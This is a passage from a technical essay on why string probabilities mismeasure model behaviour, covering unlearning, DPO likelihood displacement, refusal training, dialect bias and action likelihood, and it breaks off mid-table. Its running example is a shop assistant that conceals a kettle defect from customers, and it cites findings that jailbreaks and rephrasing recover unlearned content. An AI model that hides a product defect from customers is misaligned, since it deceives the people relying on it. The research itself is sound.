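The target string's probability falls by 0.31, and four fifths of that goes to the other admission. The string is now little more than a third as likely as before, but the assistant still admits the leak 74 percent of the time, down from 80 percent. In the earlier identity, the wording share accounts for nearly all of the string's fall.

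A real model applies softmax to tokens, and all its replies depend on the same weights. An update that lowers the probability of one string also changes the probabilities of other strings that the model processes similarly, so it could make paraphrases of the target less likely too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether paraphrases become more likely in practice.

Li, Wang and colleagues used beam search to collect varied replies from the original model, then sorted them by probability into a top 20 percent, a middle 40 percent and a bottom 40 percent. A judge model rated the top group as closest in meaning to the reference answers. After NPO, the model's own replies were almost as close as that top group, and much closer than the retrained model's replies. The researchers also tracked the log-probabilities of the three groups during training. Under both gradient ascent and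 NPO, the likely replies at first became more probable while the reference answer became less so. This gain lasted under NPO but was temporary under gradient ascent, because the updates soon wrecked the model. The researchers call this flow of probability into likely replies the squeezing effect.

The similarity ratings deserve some caution because the judge's instructions describe a score of 5 both as successful unlearning and as identical meaning, and a judge could follow either description. The log-probability curves don't depend on the judge, but alone they show only that likely replies gained probability, not what those replies meant. Some of the published examples of surviving content are also weak. One question asks how Baghdad, where the author was born, influenced his work, and the supposed leak is a reply that Baghdad influenced his writing, which the question already implies. Other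 examples are convincing. For instance, when asked for another book by Xin Lee Williams, the model still produced the title "The Village That Vanished", which appears nowhere in the question.

### The template falls further than the fact

A reference answer contains more than the fact to be forgotten. In TOFU, one answer says that the full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City on a certain date is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Only the name is secret. The rest is a template that recurs in the answers about other authors. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, measured the two parts separately, using the average negative log-probability per token:

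$$\text{loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, which means that training suppressed the template more than the name. The questions and answers all follow the same rigid template, so every example trains the model against it, while each name appears in only a few examples.

This matters for anyone who scores the whole string, because most of its tokens belong to the template. Suppose an answer has 24 template tokens that each lose 1 nat and 8 name tokens that each lose 0.25. The string's log-probability falls by 26 nats, 24 of them from the template. A drop that large looks like complete removal, but given the same opening words, the name is only about seven times less likely than before, and after a different opening its probability may have hardly changed.

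With enough training, the names did stop appearing in the models' replies, but they could still be recovered. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions about the full names of different authors, and a few updates brought the forgotten names back. Fine-tuning on other facts about the same authors did not. Relearning the template was apparently enough to restore access to the names. A name that the model never produces counts as gone from its current disposition, but further training on data that doesn't contain the name could bring it back.

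### Asking the same question 128 times

A single reply can miss content that has become less likely without disappearing. *Leak@k* addresses this by sampling $k$ replies to each question, scoring how far each one gives away the answer, and keeping the highest score. When the score is simply yes or no and each reply reveals the fact with probability $p$, the expected result for that question is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

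If 1 percent of replies leak, the chance of at least one leak in 128 replies is therefore 72 percent. To reduce noise, the researchers sampled 200 replies per question and averaged over every possible selection of $k$ of them. If $c$ of the 200 replies leak, that average is $1-\binom{200-c}{k}/\binom{200}{k}$.

The next table gives results on TOFU for Llama 3.2 1B, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation. A separate language-inference model classified whether each reply implied the reference answer. BLUR-NPO is a later variant of NPO, and RULE-GradDiff is the study's proposed method.

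| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| Retrained without the answers | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

NPO failed less badly than its score of 0.745 suggests, because a model that never saw the answers scores 0.622. That model's successes must come from lucky guesses, hints in the questions and scoring errors. Some answers are easy to guess. For example, a question in a second benchmark, made from BBC news articles, asks which bus route will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The model that had never seen the article produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 samples.

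The fairer measure is how much of the gap between the original and the retrained model remains after unlearning. With NPO, about 31 percent remains when one reply is sampled and 47 percent when 128 are. So NPO removed a good part of the knowledge, and repeated sampling reveals more of what is left. BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model throughout, so this measure gives no sign of leftover knowledge, although *Leak@k* also counts BLUR-NPO's rising scores as leakage.

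### An impolite persona that survives

Knowing facts about invented authors is very different from having a disposition. In the closest experiment to unlearning a disposition, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026, *LLM Persona Unlearning*) tried to remove five personas from models: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. They define a persona as a pattern of behavior that recurs across unrelated questions. They elicit the impolite persona with a system prompt to treat the user as a nuisance and mock their reasoning, followed by an ordinary question, such as whether to empty an emergency fund to pay a medical bill. The test therefore measures how readily a model is rude on request rather than how rude it is by default.

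The original model supplied 400 in-persona answers for the unlearning methods to train against. For the test, the researchers combined 50 new questions with five new system prompts, giving 250 cases. A judge model rated how strongly each reply expressed the persona, from 0 for no sign of it to 4 for a reply organized around it. With $\bar L$ as the average rating, the forgetting score is

$$\text{TF}=25\,(4-\bar L)$$

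A score of 0 means the persona dominates every reply, and 100 means it never appears. The average excludes replies the judge could not interpret.

The researchers also scored the original model's impolite answers to the test questions as fixed strings. Exact memorization is the share of tokens in such an answer that the model ranks as most likely, given all the preceding text. Extraction strength is the fraction of the answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake. Both depend on which token ranks first instead of on exact log-probabilities, but like string log-probability, they measure only one wording. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after a short run of 30 updates.

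| | Extraction strength | Exact memorization | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.219 | 0.979 | 5.3 |
| NPO | 0.042 | 0.800 | 8.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.004 | 0.039 | 73.7 |

NPO cut extraction strength by four fifths, but the average persona rating only fell from 3.79 to 3.66 out of 4. A researcher who tracked only the reference answers would have reported substantial progress toward a polite model. The training never used these answers, so the model had become less likely to produce the old wordings even on new questions, while remaining rude.

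The fall in extraction strength somewhat overstates the case. One wrong prediction near the end of an answer is enough to ruin that score, and the model still predicted 80 percent of the tokens correctly. Thirty updates is also very little training. In the main study, which used 75 updates and tuned each method's settings, NPO had very different effects. The table gives forgetting scores before and after.

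| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 99.5 | 0.5 → 69.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 8.8 | 5.2 → 90.0 | 7.9 → 3.6 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 49.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.0 → 21.3 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 99.9 | 21.5 → 90.3 | 33.4 → 18.9 |
| Evil | 64.1 → 23.2 | 83.4 → 100.0 | 26.9 → 82.5 |

In five of the 15 cases, NPO brought the score to 90 or more. In another five, the score fell, so the persona became slightly or much easier to elicit. Lowering the probability of strings can evidently remove a behavior, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. The successes may not be due to lowering those probabilities, because in this study NPO also trained the model on well-behaved answers to the same questions.

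The longer NPO training partly succeeded on Llama's reply to the question about the medical bill. The original model's reply began with a sigh and a question about whether it really needed to explain this. After the training, the reply still began with a sigh, followed by an agreement to explain and a request that the user try to follow along. Hardly any of the wording is the same, but the judge rated the persona at 3 out of 4.

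### Rewording the question

So far, the wording of the answer has varied while the question stayed fixed or was new to the model in every condition. Changing the question is a separate test. A model might no longer give a fact in any wording when asked "In which language does she write?" but still give it when asked "What language are her novels in?" A low string probability would then correctly indicate that the content is gone for the first question, but it would be a mistake to assume the same for the second. Adding up the probabilities of every wording of the answer to the first question would not reveal that mistake.

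Yoon and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which researchers got supposedly forgotten information out of models by rephrasing the question, translating it or adding a jailbreak prompt. These results show that unlearning can be limited to particular prompts, but not that probability moved to paraphrases of the answer.

Varying the wording of the question templates affects how well training removes the names. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in the forget set with varied sentence structures. The loss ratio then settled near 1 instead of climbing, so training suppressed names and templates about equally. The names disappeared in fewer steps and, after 50 steps, no longer came back when the researchers fine-tuned the model on similar questions about other authors. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember, with its average score on the other authors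 rising from 0.16 to 0.31.

Translating prompts doesn't always recover unlearned content. Li, Shi and colleagues translated the impolite system prompts and 50 questions into four languages and asked for replies in the same language. Llama's forgetting score after NPO was 37.0 in English but 91.0 in Chinese and about 72 in French, Spanish and German, so the English prompts elicited rudeness more effectively from this model.

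### False forgetting and real forgetting

In the persona experiment, gradient ascent scored far better on forgetting than NPO (73.7 versus 8.5), but the judge could interpret only 19 of its 250 replies. A separate rating of response quality, covering all the replies, was 1.1 out of 100. Another method, RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the material, scored 75.0 based on only three interpretable replies. These models stopped being rude because they mostly stopped producing intelligible replies.

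The same thing happens on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. *Leak@k* reports no leakage from a model trained with NPO, because its written answers were gibberish. On multiple-choice questions the model scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing. Given the added option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it picked that more than 90 percent of the time. In such cases the model loses the content as well as the string, and is no longer useful.

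Measures can also err in the other direction, making content seem to remain when it doesn't. When asked for the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a given date, the retrained model repeated the place and date but gave the wrong name. Most of the words in that reply match the reference answer, so scores based on word overlap or text-embedding similarity tend to count such replies as leaks. *Leak@k* therefore uses stricter tests for TOFU. Judges that rate meaning also make errors.

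Some methods do reduce the content, by targeting more than one string. Li, Wang and colleagues propose two. The first lowers the probability of the model's other top tokens at each position, along with the token from the reference answer. The second samples confident replies from the model and adds them to the list of answers to forget. Under both, the log-probabilities of the reference answer and its likely alternatives fell together. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, a model trained with the first method replied that she writes mostly in the Taiwanese dialect. A model trained with the second also avoided mentioning English, but its reply ended in nonsense.

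The benchmark's overall score barely reflects this. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.63 after NPO, 0.64 after the second method and 0.65 for the retrained model. Half of the score measures forgetting, largely with fixed answers, so it is poorly suited to detecting paraphrases.

RULE works on a similar principle. It repeatedly samples from the model during training, finds the replies that leak, and adds them to the forget set. Its score after 128 replies is 0.041, far below the retrained model's 0.622. Ignorance can't explain a score this low, because a model that didn't know the answers would guess right more often. RULE seems to have produced a model that avoids the answers, which may be good enough for a product supplier but is not the same as never having learned them.

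PACE, a method from Li, Shi and colleagues, bases its training objective on the model's internal activations rather than on strings. It finds a direction in those activations that separates in-persona replies from well-behaved ones, and trains the model to move away from it before it starts to write. PACE raised the forgetting score for the impolite persona to 100 in all three models. In Llama, average performance on general tests fell from 68.7 to 63.8. When asked about the medical bill, a PACE-trained model was courteous but gave no advice, offering only to provide some general guidance.

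### From facts to behavior

Facts have keywords. Nearly every reply that reveals Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language will contain "English", however it is worded, so a researcher who scores that word in several contexts can catch most paraphrases. Rudeness and candor have no such keywords, so string-based training has fewer specific words to target, and researchers using string-based measurement have fewer ways to detect what the training missed. The results for facts therefore probably understate the problem for dispositions.

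Another difference, which has the opposite implication, is that the content was dominant before training began. The original model gave the TOFU answers with near certainty, and the system prompt made almost every reply impolite. When content is this dominant, most of the likely alternatives to the reference answer share it, and these alternatives gain probability when the reference answer loses it. Many dispositions of interest are much weaker than the ones in these experiments.

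Suppose the assistant conceals the leak with one particular reply 80 percent of the time and gives each of two admissions 10 percent of the time. Applying the same step as before to one admission lowers its probability from 0.10 to 0.004. Because the concealing reply is the most likely alternative, it gains probability from both admissions and rises to 0.97, while the second admission falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The assistant now admits the leak in 3.4 percent of its replies, down from 20 percent. Here the fall in the string's probability correctly indicates that the behavior has declined, but it overstates the decline by a factor of about four.

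## Preference and safety training: probability moves between wordings

Unlearning deliberately lowers the probability of a chosen answer. Preference training, which companies use to make assistants more helpful or safer, often also lowers the probability of the good replies it is meant to favor. Each prompt in the training data comes with a preferred reply and a dispreferred one, and the model learns to favor the preferred reply. The shop's supplier could have retrained its assistant this way, by marking the warmer reply in each pair as preferred.

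### A loss that depends only on the gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a popular method of preference training, known as DPO. It adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

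Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply to the prompt $x$, $y^-$ is the dispreferred one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a setting. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the average is over all the pairs.

The formula comes from an older procedure with two stages. Developers first trained a separate model to give each reply a reward, then trained the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. The best possible model under that procedure satisfies

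$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues assume that people's choices between two replies depend only on the difference in reward. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies, it cancels, and nobody has to compute the enormous sum. But this also removes every reply outside the pair from the loss.

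Dividing both probabilities by the same number therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the supplier trains on one pair, with "Yes, the lid leaks." preferred to "No, it has no known problems." Both answers start at a probability of 0.05, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows two possible results.

| | Preferred reply | Dispreferred reply | All other replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.693 |
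| Result A | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.489 |
| Result B | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.995 | 0.489 |

In both cases, the preferred reply ends up 100 times as likely as the dispreferred one, so the training loss improves equally. But in result B, the log-probability of the preferred reply has fallen by 2.3 nats and that of the dispreferred reply by 6.9. A total probability of 0.095 has moved from the pair to other replies, and the training loss is the same whether those replies admit the leak or conceal it.

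Results like B are common. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked GPT-2 Medium, a small early model, as it trained on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability of the preferred replies fell from −247.2 to −308.3 nats, making a typical preferred reply more than $10^{26}$ times less likely. The dispreferred replies fell further, from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6. A thousand passes is an extreme amount of training, but the average for the preferred replies had already fallen by 33 nats by the hundredth.

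### Benign and catastrophic displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the average log-probability of the preferred replies while the loss improves. It calls the displacement benign if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Both kinds lower the log-probability of the preferred reply, but catastrophic displacement lowers the behavior probability, while purely benign displacement lowers only the wording share.

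Razin and colleagues studied a deliberately simple case in which each prompt presented a statement and the model replied with a single token to show whether it agreed. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred word | Notable gains, same meaning | Notable gains, different meaning |
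|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no" | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | |
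| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The "other forms" differ only in capitalization or a leading space. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of the exact token "Yes" fell almost to zero, and the tokens that gained most included "yes". A researcher who scored only "Yes" would conclude that the model had stopped agreeing. But when OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell by a similar amount, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The preferred word's log-probability alone would not show that only OLMo moved toward the opposite answer.

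Earlier researchers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long replies or interference between training examples. None of these is necessary, since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token replies.

### Why similar replies cause displacement

A language model stores a vector $w_z$ for each token $z$. It computes the token's logit as the inner product of $w_z$ with another vector, $h$, which represents the text so far. For one-token replies, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $w_{y^+}-w_{y^-}$. This changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to

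$$\langle w_z,\; w_{y^+}-w_{y^-}\rangle$$

An invented example with two numbers per word shows how the opposite of the preferred word can gain. The first number measures how negative the word is, and the second how well it suits a short reply. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which is exactly the vector for "Yes". A step of size 1 therefore raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. If "No" starts with a probability of 0.80, "Yes" with 0.15 and "Never" with 0.05, they end at about 0.42, 0.58 and 0.004. "No" is now 118 times as likely as "Never", up from 16 times, so the training has succeeded by its own measure. But the model now usually says "Yes". (Real training also changes the word vectors, which this example holds fixed.)

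For longer replies, displacement also depends on the vectors $h$ that the model computes at each position. Let $H^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred reply, and $H^-$ the sum over the dispreferred one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score,

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

short for centered hidden embedding similarity. They sorted the pairs in a public preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more the preferred replies fell in log-probability, and groups with low scores made the preferred replies more likely. Edit distance, a measure of how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. A person therefore can't reliably pick out the troublesome pairs by looking for similar wording.

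### Training to refuse can reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undermine safety training. They used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests. A judge model classified the replies, and refusals were preferred. When both replies were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both replies were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

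After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so these falls were not a side effect of training the models to be helpful.

The preferred refusals also became less likely as strings, so in this case the string measure matched the fall in the refusal rate. But Razin and colleagues note that DPO and related methods have often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. A fall in the log-probability of preferred replies can therefore accompany either an improvement or a serious failure, and here the judge's refusal rate showed which had occurred.

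Training raised refusal rates instead of lowering them when the researchers kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred replies also raised refusal rates, but by less.

### Fixes from 2025 and 2026

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found displacement in Llama 3 8B on held-out data as well as on the training pairs. They attribute it partly to how developers build preference datasets. In one widely used set, several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 chooses among the answers, so the preferred and dispreferred replies can be almost identical. In one pair, both replies are "Female." In another, "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" is preferred to a version without "the protagonist". For 71.4 percent of the held-out pairs, a small update that lowered the probability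 of the dispreferred reply would also lower that of the preferred one.

One remedy multiplies the dispreferred reply's term in the DPO loss by a number slightly below 1. Dividing both replies' probabilities by the same number then increases the loss, so the loss favors keeping the preferred reply likely. The drawback is a smaller gap between the two probabilities. The modified method could beat ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

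Researchers have since found the same problem in models that process images. In *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of the preferred replies (their log-probability relative to the original model, times $\beta$) rose briefly under DPO and then declined. A constraint that acts mainly on the dispreferred replies kept this reward steady. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another pattern, in which both replies in a pair become less likely while probability concentrates on replies that were already likely, much as in the unlearning experiments. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still called displacement a critical issue for methods of this kind.

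These fixes complicate measurement. If the supplier trains one assistant with DPO and another with a method that keeps the preferred replies from losing probability, the second assistant will probably give those exact strings a higher probability. Part of that difference comes from the choice of loss, so the difference isn't good evidence that the second assistant is more candid.

### An opening that became unlikely

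Safety training can also make a harmless phrase unlikely. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) report a small case study of this in *Position*, a paper on flaws in safety evaluations. Many safety tests use target strings that begin with "Sure, here", and the researchers wanted to know how natural that opening is for different models. They used a harmless request for a blog post about training a language model with a popular software library, and a target string that began "Sure, here's a blog post" and repeated the request. They computed the target string's average loss per token, which is the negative of the average log-probability, and the loss on the word "Sure" alone.

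The loss differed greatly between models and was extremely high for several versions with extra safety training, even though nothing in the request called for a refusal. Beyer and colleagues think this is probably because the safety training data contained harmful replies with similar openings, so the models learned to avoid the phrase itself.

The case study measured only the string's probability, so it doesn't establish that these models still wrote the blog post. Some may have become too cautious and refused. But it does show that a low probability for "Sure, here's" doesn't reliably indicate that a model has recognized a harmful request. A safety test that scores this opening will make such models look safer than they are if they would have complied with different wording.

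The opposite mistake is also possible, because making a fixed opening likely does not guarantee a harmful response.

Measuring the same opening on harmless requests would help separate these explanations. Suppose safety training lowers the opening's log-probability by 9 nats on harmful requests. If the drop on harmless requests is 8 nats, most of the drop on harmful ones has nothing to do with harm. If it is only 1 nat, training has taught the model to treat the two kinds of request differently, at least in how it begins its reply.

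### Dialect associations that survived training

Comparing one string in two situations can also reveal something that a more direct question misses. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which people judge the same message in different accents or dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". A prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" contained one version or the other, and the researchers measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word. For an adjective $w$, the score is

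$$q(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(w\mid a_i)}{P(w\mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the prompt with the $i$th tweet in African American English and $s_i$ is the prompt with its translation. A common adjective has no advantage over a rare one, because each is compared only with itself. The researchers also used unpaired tweets and combined the results.

The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to study the effect of training with human feedback. They also ran a version of the test that named the person's race instead of quoting a tweet. Favorability is the average rating, from −2 to 2, of the five adjectives the model associates most strongly with African Americans or their dialect. Stereotype strength is the average score of the adjectives Americans chose for African Americans in a 1933 survey, minus the average score of the other adjectives.

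| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favorability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

When the prompt named a race, GPT-3.5 was much more favorable than GPT-3. When the prompt contained only dialect, neither measure changed significantly. Someone who tested only the prompts that named a race would have concluded that training had removed the prejudice.

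String probability successfully measured an effect here that would have been hard to measure by sampling. A strength of 0.187 means that writing in the dialect made the old stereotypes about 21 percent more likely, relative to the other adjectives. If an adjective had a probability of 1 percent after one version of a tweet and 1.2 percent after the other, a researcher would need tens of thousands of sampled replies to detect the difference reliably.

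Hofmann and colleagues scored adjectives in the same way whether or not the prompt named a race, so the contrast comes from the prompt. The result therefore does not show that strings reveal hidden attitudes that a model's statements conceal. Their experiments on decisions also used token probabilities. In one, the models favored "convicted" over "acquitted" for 68.7 percent of defendants whose statement was in African American English and 62.1 percent of those whose statement was in standard English.

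### How later models fare

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback, so in *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B themselves, using DPO and two other preference methods. The overall pattern of dialect associations barely changed under any of the three methods, while associations with named races changed more. They found the same when they applied DPO to a Mistral model. Their training was modest, and they note that it adjusted only a small set of added weights.

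They found that after DPO on Llama 3, the dialect scores for personality traits rose by an average of 0.175 on the paired tweets, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly every trait, good or bad, had become more strongly associated with African American English by about the same amount. Tracking a single adjective would therefore have been misleading, since a researcher who tracked only "lazy" would probably have reported growing prejudice, and one who tracked only "brilliant" would have reported the reverse.

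Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3, which had far more training, came closest to treating favorable and unfavorable traits alike. But almost all of its scores were negative, so it linked nearly every trait more strongly with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias. It could also be a change in wording, with the model more often continuing African American English prompts with something other than the listed adjectives.

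More recent tests still find prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, scored adjectives about tenants, neighbors and roommates in ten open-weight models, some instruction-tuned. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. The models favored standard Nigerian English for tenants but penalized it as the relationship became more personal. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

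In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models' written ratings were less favorable for African American English, so the prejudice appears in what models write as well as in token probabilities. It was stronger when both versions of a tweet appeared side by side, and naming the dialect also strengthened it. The apparent conflict with Hofmann and colleagues may arise because they named a race rather than a dialect, and developers may have trained models more carefully on questions about race.

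Training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same rating reduced the bias for some traits, but the improvement was inconsistent in side-by-side comparisons. Ordinary preference training may counteract this reduction, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give lower scores to text in African American English.

### Which comparisons survive training

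The dialect experiments and the harmless control request both compare one string's probability in two situations. As with the neutral-prompt correction for multiple-choice answers, the ratio of the two probabilities depends on differences in both behavior and wording share. If training changes the wording share by the same factor in both situations, any change in the ratio reflects a change in how the model's behavior differs between them.

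The shop's supplier could measure the probability of "Yes, the lid leaks." before and after retraining, both when a customer asks about faults and when a repair technician does. If retraining makes the sentence a hundred times less likely with both, a change in style is the most likely explanation. If it becomes a hundred times less likely with customers but only half as likely with technicians, the assistant has probably become less candid with customers. It might instead have learned to be warm only to customers, so the supplier should repeat the test with several blunt and several friendly admissions. Even then, the comparison can't detect a loss of candor that affects customers and technicians equally.

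Comparing the probabilities of an admission and a denial after the same question is less reliable if the supplier used those two replies as a DPO pair. The DPO loss directly rewards a wider gap between them, so the gap will usually widen whether or not the assistant becomes more candid. The supplier should use pairs that are not in the training data and are worded differently from it. Displacement also occurs on held-out data, so keeping the exact strings out of training isn't enough to make the probability of a single reply trustworthy.

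After any kind of training, the probability of a complete reply is still a lower bound on the probability of the behavior it exhibits, so a high value still means the behavior is likely. But if the probability of one concealing reply falls from 0.6 to 0.001, the assistant may still conceal the leak as often as before, in different wording.

To find out whether the overall rate of a behavior has changed, the supplier has to sample replies from both versions and judge them. A large change can be detected with a small sample. For example, a hundred judged replies from each version would be enough to detect a fall like the one in Gemma's refusals, from 80.5 to 54.8 percent.

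## Grouping sampled responses by meaning

Sampling replies and judging them avoids the wording problem because a judge can accept any admission of the leak, however it is worded. Replies are easy to count once they have been classified, but classifying them is harder, and classification mistakes can distort the result as badly as an unlucky choice of target string.

### Action likelihood

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave a formal definition of the quantity that such a count estimates. They put more than 1,300 moral scenarios to 28 models. Each scenario offered two actions, such as waiting for a pedestrian to cross or accelerating, and the researchers wanted the probability that a model prefers an action, however it words the choice. They call this the action likelihood. For a scenario $x$ and an action $a$,

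$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c(a)}p(s\mid x)$$

where $c(a)$ is the set of all replies that express a preference for $a$. This is the behavior probability, with choosing $a$ as the behavior. Nobody can list every reply in $c(a)$, and several companies withheld token probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the sum from $M$ sampled replies:

$$\hat p(a\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[g(s_i)=a]$$

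The rule $g$ assigns each reply to an action, and it may be a list of text patterns, a clustering method or another language model. Replies tend to appear in the sample in proportion to their probability, so as the sample grows, the fraction assigned to an action approaches that action's true total probability, without the need to compute the probability of any string.

Models also respond to the wording of the question. Scherrer and colleagues therefore define an average over a set $Z$ of wordings that mean the same, which they call the marginal action likelihood:

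$$p(a\mid Z(x))=\sum_{z\in Z}p(a\mid z(x))\,p(z)$$

The weight $p(z)$ is how much the wording $z$ counts. They used three question templates, each with the two actions in both orders, and weighted the six versions equally. They concede that the analyst chooses these weights, since a natural weighting would require a model of how users ask, and that other weights can lead to other conclusions.

An average of 0.5 can come from two very different models. One picks each action half the time under every wording, and the other always picks the first action under three wordings and always the second under the other three. To tell them apart, Scherrer and colleagues also measure consistency:

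$$1-\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\text{KL}\big(p_z\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

where $p_z$ is the distribution over actions under wording $z$, $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the first model scores 1 and the second scores 0.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026) applied this method to 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asking each of the six versions ten times, for 60 replies per scenario. They classified replies with matching rules first and used a language model for apparent refusals and invalid answers. They studied how context changes a choice, for example when the people in danger are the decision-maker's family instead of strangers. Most of the changes they measured made the rule-breaking action 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. With 60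 replies before and 60 after, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 9 points, so a change of this size would often be undetectable in one scenario. They could detect it because they averaged over more than a hundred scenarios for each kind of context.

Despite its name, action likelihood in these studies measures which of two listed actions a model says it prefers. Jaipersaud and Creager's comparison of letters, free text and tool calls is a reason not to assume the model would act on that preference. The formulas don't require a list of options, so a researcher can apply them equally to free replies or tool calls.

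### Sixty replies about a kettle

Suppose the shop's supplier writes six versions of the customer's question and samples ten replies to each. A judge sorts them into four classes.

| The customer asks | Admits | Conceals | Refuses | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this kettle have any problems?" | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Any faults I should know about?" | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Is there anything wrong with it?" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
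| "What are this model's known defects?" | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "There's nothing wrong with it, right?" | 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
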